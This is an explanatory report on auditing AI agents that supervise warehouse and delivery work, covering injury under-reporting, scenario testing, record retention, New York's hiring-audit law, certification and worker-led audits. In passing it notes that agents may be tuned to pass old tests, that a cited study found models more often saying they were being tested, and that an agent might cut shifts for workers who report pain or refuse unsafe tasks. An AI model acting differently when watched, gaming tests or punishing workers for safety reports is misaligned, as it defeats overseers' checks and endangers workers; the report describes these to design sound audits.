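In both groups, most of the unreported cases were pain and soreness from regular duties, which a fast pace can cause. Delivery workers didn't report half of their cases of this kind, compared with 16% of injuries to muscles, ligaments or tendons from a specific event. Most often they thought the problem wasn't serious enough to report, but they cited fear of retaliation for 73 of the 214 unreported cases. GAO recruited respondents mainly through advocacy groups, so the percentages don't apply to all workers, and employers wouldn't have had to record every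 case of pain or soreness. Still, if workers at the example warehouse didn't report 27% of 12 recordable injuries, the log would show about nine.

*Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee et al., 2023) reviewed 20 American studies in which between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness to managers or the compensation system. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. The 91% figure is for nursing-home workers who had not claimed compensation for lower back pain, and the 20% figure is for apprentice carpenters. The apprentices reported less where employers disciplined injured workers. An agent that gives fewer shifts to people who report pain could therefore lower the recorded injury rate while making a warehouse more dangerous.

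Employers also leave out cases. In a study of 2008 records from Washington State, described by LexisNexis (2014), 38% of workplaces under-reported injuries, and only about one in ten followed all four recording rules the researchers checked. GAO notes that in 2023 OSHA cited an Amazon warehouse in Castleton, New York, because its clinic had not referred injured workers to an outside doctor when it should have. Amazon said there was "zero truth" to the claim that it systematically under-reports, according to Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024).

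Errors in the reported hours worked may distort the injury rate even more than missing injuries. *Does OSHA's Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation* removed about 13% of each year's entries in OSHA's data as errors. This cut the total hours worked by 46.7% but the number of cases and lost days by less than 2.5% on average. If the example warehouse entered 600,000 hours instead of 400,000, its 12 injuries would give a rate of 4.0 instead of 6.0. An auditor can catch this kind of error by checking the payroll.

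Missing injuries are harder to find, but an auditor can estimate their number by comparing two lists. Suppose the log has nine injuries, a confidential survey of all 200 workers finds eight that should be in it, and six appear on both lists. The log contains six of the survey's eight, or 75%, so its nine injuries are probably about 75% of a true total of 12. With such small numbers, this estimate is rough. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* used a more refined version of this method on two national registers. It estimated that 22.6% of injuries among precariously employed workers went unreported, compared with 15% among workers with standard jobs. The method underestimates the total if people who hide an injury from the employer also hide it from the auditor.

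### What scenario tests can miss

Tests can easily miss a rare failure. In the earlier conveyor example, three of an agent's 24,000 messages, or one in 8,000, told someone to reach into a live machine. A tester who picked situations at random would need about 24,000 safe answers in a row to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. But if only 15 of the agent's 400 daily messages concern machines, chemicals or heavy loads, then 900 of the 24,000 did, including the three dangerous ones. A tester who picked only from such situations would need about 900 safe answers, and software can run that many tests overnight.

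Those 900 have to differ in ways that matter. For example, changing the box in a jam scenario doesn't test what happens when the manager is off sick and the worker is new. The scenario writers will also miss some dangers, as most would have missed Mona's eggs. Workers who have seen things go wrong on the site are a good source of further scenarios.

A test result applies only to the version tested. The vendor may update the model, and the employer may edit the instructions or connect a new tool. After each change, the auditor should rerun the old scenarios and add new ones, in case the vendor has tuned the agent to pass the old set. Even without an update, an agent accumulates notes and loses rules from its working memory, as Luna did with its handbook. The auditor should test both a fresh installation and a copy of the agent with several months of its actual history. A model may also recognise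 that it is being tested. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario in which a model had attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested.

### An audit of one warehouse

Suppose the warehouse with 200 workers runs two shifts a day, and an auditor examines 13 weeks, or 182 shifts. The employer's risk assessment caps picking at 240 items an hour and limits the weight handled. The auditor picks 30 shifts at random after the period has ended, so nobody can prepare for them, and adds the ten busiest shifts. If the agent broke the cap on one shift in ten, the 30 random shifts would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such shift. For every sampled shift, the auditor takes the original records directly from storage and checks them against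 the payroll and the number of parcels shipped.

With 50 pickers and eight working hours, the 30 random shifts contain 12,000 hourly targets. The auditor checks each one against the cap, along with the picker's actual speed and the weight moved. Sixty targets above the cap would be only 0.5%, but if all 60 came in the last hour before a lorry left, the cap is failing when workers most need it. Pickers may also exceed the cap when their targets don't, perhaps to earn a bonus or make up for a toilet break. An ergonomist should measure at least one job on the floor, because a cap that is too high does little to protect workers even if it is always followed.

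Reading messages takes longer than comparing numbers. If the agent sends 200 messages a shift, the 30 shifts produce 6,000. The auditor could read all 225 or so that concern machines, chemicals or heavy loads. The auditor could also read a random 300 of the rest to check whether the sorting software missed any hazards.

The auditor next checks how hazard reports were handled. If workers reported 45 hazards in the 13 weeks, the auditor can see from the log how long each report took to reach a named person. The auditor then replays all 45 reports to a copy of the agent that can't contact anyone, with some misspelled, translated or included in a longer complaint about the canteen. An employer that promises a response within five minutes should also expect a live drill, such as a call about a blocked exit at 3 a.m.

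To find out whether safety refusals lower later scores, the auditor could compare workers who refused a task with similar colleagues who didn't. But a site may have only a few dozen refusals, and people who refuse may differ in other ways. If software calculates the scores, the auditor can run the same worker's history through a copy of the scoring system twice, once with the refusal and once as if the task had never been assigned. This is a cleaner test because any difference comes from the refusal. If a language model allocates the shifts, its answers may vary from run to run, so the auditor should repeat each version perhaps 50 times and compare the averages. A third version, in which the worker spends eight minutes locking out the machine and then finishes the job, would help show whether the score falls because of the delay rather than the refusal itself.

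Finally, the auditor interviews about 25 workers without managers present, during paid time and in a language they speak well. The auditor picks them from the payroll and the staffing agency's list, and adds a few people who have recently left. The agent that builds the rota would normally have to release the workers from their shifts, so the employer would learn who they were. The auditor could make it harder to guess who said what by calling in twice as many people as needed, some of them for a routine five-minute questionnaire.

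Auditors should ask about pain in every interview, whatever the injury log contains. One OSHA inspector told GAO that she doesn't necessarily ask about ergonomic hazards if the log lists no musculoskeletal injuries, so under-recording can keep a hazard out of both the log and the inspector's questions. Workers can also tell the auditor about skipped breaks, unwritten rules and spoken instructions from managers.

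### Which records to keep, and for how long

This audit is possible only if the employer has kept the records. The EU's AI Act will require employers to keep high-risk systems' logs for at least six months, and OSHA has six months from a violation to issue a citation. Both periods are short for a back disorder that develops over a year. The retention periods below are proposals, except the one for injury logs, which is an American rule.

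| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injury log | Five years | American law already requires it |
| Orders, targets, the data behind them, overrides and breaks | Two years | Covers two peak seasons and slow injuries |
| Hazard reports and refusals, with later scores and shifts | Two years, or until any dispute ends | Retaliation may be gradual |
| Risk assessments, test results, and changes to the model, instructions or caps | As long as the agent is in use, plus five years | Explains the injuries in the log |
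| Video and exact location | 30 days, unless someone reports a hazard or injury | Limits surveillance |
| Auditor's interview notes | Until any dispute over the audit ends | Protects workers; the employer never receives them |

Two years of scan data reveals private details of someone's working life, such as when they took toilet breaks. To stop managers from looking up individual workers, the employer can replace names with codes and let an occupational health service hold the key that links them. After an injury, the employer should suspend deletion of all relevant records, including those from the months before it.

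The agent shouldn't be able to alter any of this. One inexpensive safeguard is to compute a fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single character, and send it to the regulator or union. The recipient learns nothing about the workers from the fingerprint but can later use it to check whether the log has been changed. The check wouldn't detect an entry that was false from the start, so the auditor still needs the parcel counts and the interviews.

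The employer also needs the vendor to agree to keep old versions of the model available. Otherwise, by the time someone investigates an injury, nobody may be able to test the agent that gave the order.

### Lessons from New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have them independently audited every year and to publish a summary of the results. The audits cover racial and sex bias, not safety, but they are the best available example of mandatory audits of workplace software.

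New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits of some hiring and promotion software, but few employers have published one. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only if the software's output carries enough weight in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. A law on AI supervisors could avoid this problem by covering any software that assigns tasks or sets the pace of work, however much influence managers say they have, and by requiring employers to register it.

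The published audits were often poor. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 they could find. Some relied on test data, including scores from a random number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit with little or no information about its own hiring. A warehouse could similarly mislead people with a vendor's certificate based on sites with lighter goods and lower shelves.

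Gerchick and colleagues also found employers and auditors posting new reports at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. Without version numbers, readers couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between audits. The law sets no pass mark, but one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

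New York City officials reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the State Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

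*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For safety audits, the law should settle at least some of these questions. It could require auditors to use original records from the site and name the version they tested, and it could define failure in advance, for example as any target set above the cap without a person's authorisation. Employers should also have to file the full report with the regulator, which can then recheck a sample.

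### Does certification make workplaces safer?

ISO 45001 and its predecessor, OHSAS 18001, have a longer record. A company seeking a certificate pays an outside body to check its safety management system. Researchers disagree about whether certification reduces injuries.

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 Danish workplaces that became certified with 12,297 that didn't. The certified workplaces already had 14% fewer severe accidents than the others two years before certification, and had 15% fewer three years after it. Certification apparently made almost no difference, though some workplaces may have improved while preparing for it.

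Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, also found that safer American workplaces were more likely to seek certification. But they estimated that certification then cut injuries and illnesses by a further 20%. They used injury reports that employers submitted to a government survey, while the Danish study used an insurance register. If certification changed how carefully American employers recorded injuries, the true effect could be larger or smaller than 20%.

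In Alberta, Canada, firms that became certified under a similar scheme reduced lost-time injuries by 14% more than comparable firms did. But they reduced disabling injuries, which also include cases where the injured worker was given lighter duties, by only about 3% more. Perhaps certified firms mainly became better at finding light work for injured people, as may have happened at Amazon. A certificate is therefore a reasonable sign that a workplace is safer than average, but weak evidence that the audit made it safer. An auditor assessing an AI supervisor still has to examine the orders it gives.

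### Audits by workers

Workers can sometimes audit the software themselves. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), 258 British Uber drivers used their legal right to request their personal data and pooled the records of 1.5 million trips. The two-year project found evidence of harmful trends in pay and job allocation. In the United States, organisers used a tool called *FairFare* (2025) to collect data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers to support a campaign for a bill. *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (2024) describes an earlier project in which Calacci and Pentland worked out how the delivery company Shipt had changed its pay formula.

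These audits mainly covered pay, but trip records could also show how many hours couriers work, how little they rest between shifts and how fast they must ride to arrive on time. Warehouse workers in California could pool the work-speed data that the state's quota law lets them request.

The 45 drivers were volunteers, not a random sample, and are too few to show how drivers fare across a whole city. But each contributed about 1,700 rides, so their records can show how the software treats the same person over time. The bigger limitation is that workers see only what the company releases. A courier's records may include the deadline for every order but not how the app calculated it or whether a colleague got more time for the same trip.

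### Who should do the audit?

| Auditor | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's own staff | Full and continuous | Know the site, but may not know how to test an agent | Low |
| Auditor the employer pays | Depends on the contract | Can bring in specialists | Doubtful if the employer chooses the auditor |
| Regulator | Legal powers, but rare visits | Few specialists in ergonomics or AI | High |
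| Union | Depends on the country; workers may speak more freely | Knows the work, but may need help with software | High from the employer, but it has its own bargaining aims |

An employer's own staff can check every target every day, which no outsider can do. But they may hesitate to record a problem if a court could later read the record, or to criticize an agent their boss may have chosen.

Hiring an outside auditor doesn't necessarily solve this. In a 2013 paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and some of their readings were rechecked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. A safe pace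 of work is harder to measure than pollution, but an auditor hired by the employer would have much the same incentives.

Government inspections can reduce injuries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found that injury rates at randomly inspected Californian workplaces in hazardous industries fell 9.4% compared with similar workplaces that the state had not inspected. But inspections are rare. OSHA carried out 3,762 warehouse inspections in just over five years, 82% of them prompted by complaints or referrals, according to J. J. Keller's *OIG says OSHA needs to do more to protect warehouse workers* (2023). There are nearly 20,000 warehouses, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023), so at that pace OSHA would inspect the average warehouse less than once every 25 years.

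OSHA also has limited capacity for this kind of case. Between 2018 and 2023, only 11 of the 2,506 violations it cited at warehouses and delivery companies concerned ergonomics, according to GAO. A manager at one local office said that even two ergonomic citations would make for a busy year. The agency has since launched a three-hour online course on ergonomic inspections in warehouses, but the course doesn't cover how to question an AI agent. In December 2025 it also added standard codes to its 2023 injury data, so anyone can search for repetitive-motion injuries by company and job title. But GAO reported that, as of April 2026, OSHA had not formally evaluated how well its warehouse inspection programme deals with ergonomic hazards.

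Union officials in New South Wales will be entitled to assistance when they inspect digital systems once the new provisions start, and the Platform Work Directive entitles representatives of Europe's employed platform workers to detailed information. Information alone may not be enough, because Molina and colleagues found that representatives have difficulty checking opaque systems that keep changing. They also found that involving representatives in the design helped prevent risks at a Swedish mining company and a Danish manufacturer. In Germany, works councils can call in an outside expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess AI. Researchers quoted in Safety News Alert's *Which companies under report injuries* suggest that companies record more injuries when union representatives check the posted logs.

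A sensible arrangement for a large warehouse would combine these approaches. The employer's staff would check the caps every day. Once a year, the regulator would assign an auditor at random and pay them from a fund financed by employers. A union or other worker representative would choose some of the shifts and help arrange the interviews, and the regulator would repeat perhaps one audit in twenty. Employers would object to the considerable cost of an ergonomist, a data analyst and several weeks of work, but a company that uses the same agent at 40 sites would need to run most of the scenario tests only once.

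A café with five employees can't afford any of this. Its vendor could run the scenario tests for all its customers and publish the failures along with the version number. The owner would still have to check that the agent's list of approved tasks fits the kitchen, read the week's messages about heat, chemicals and equipment, and report a made-up gas leak now and then to see who answers.
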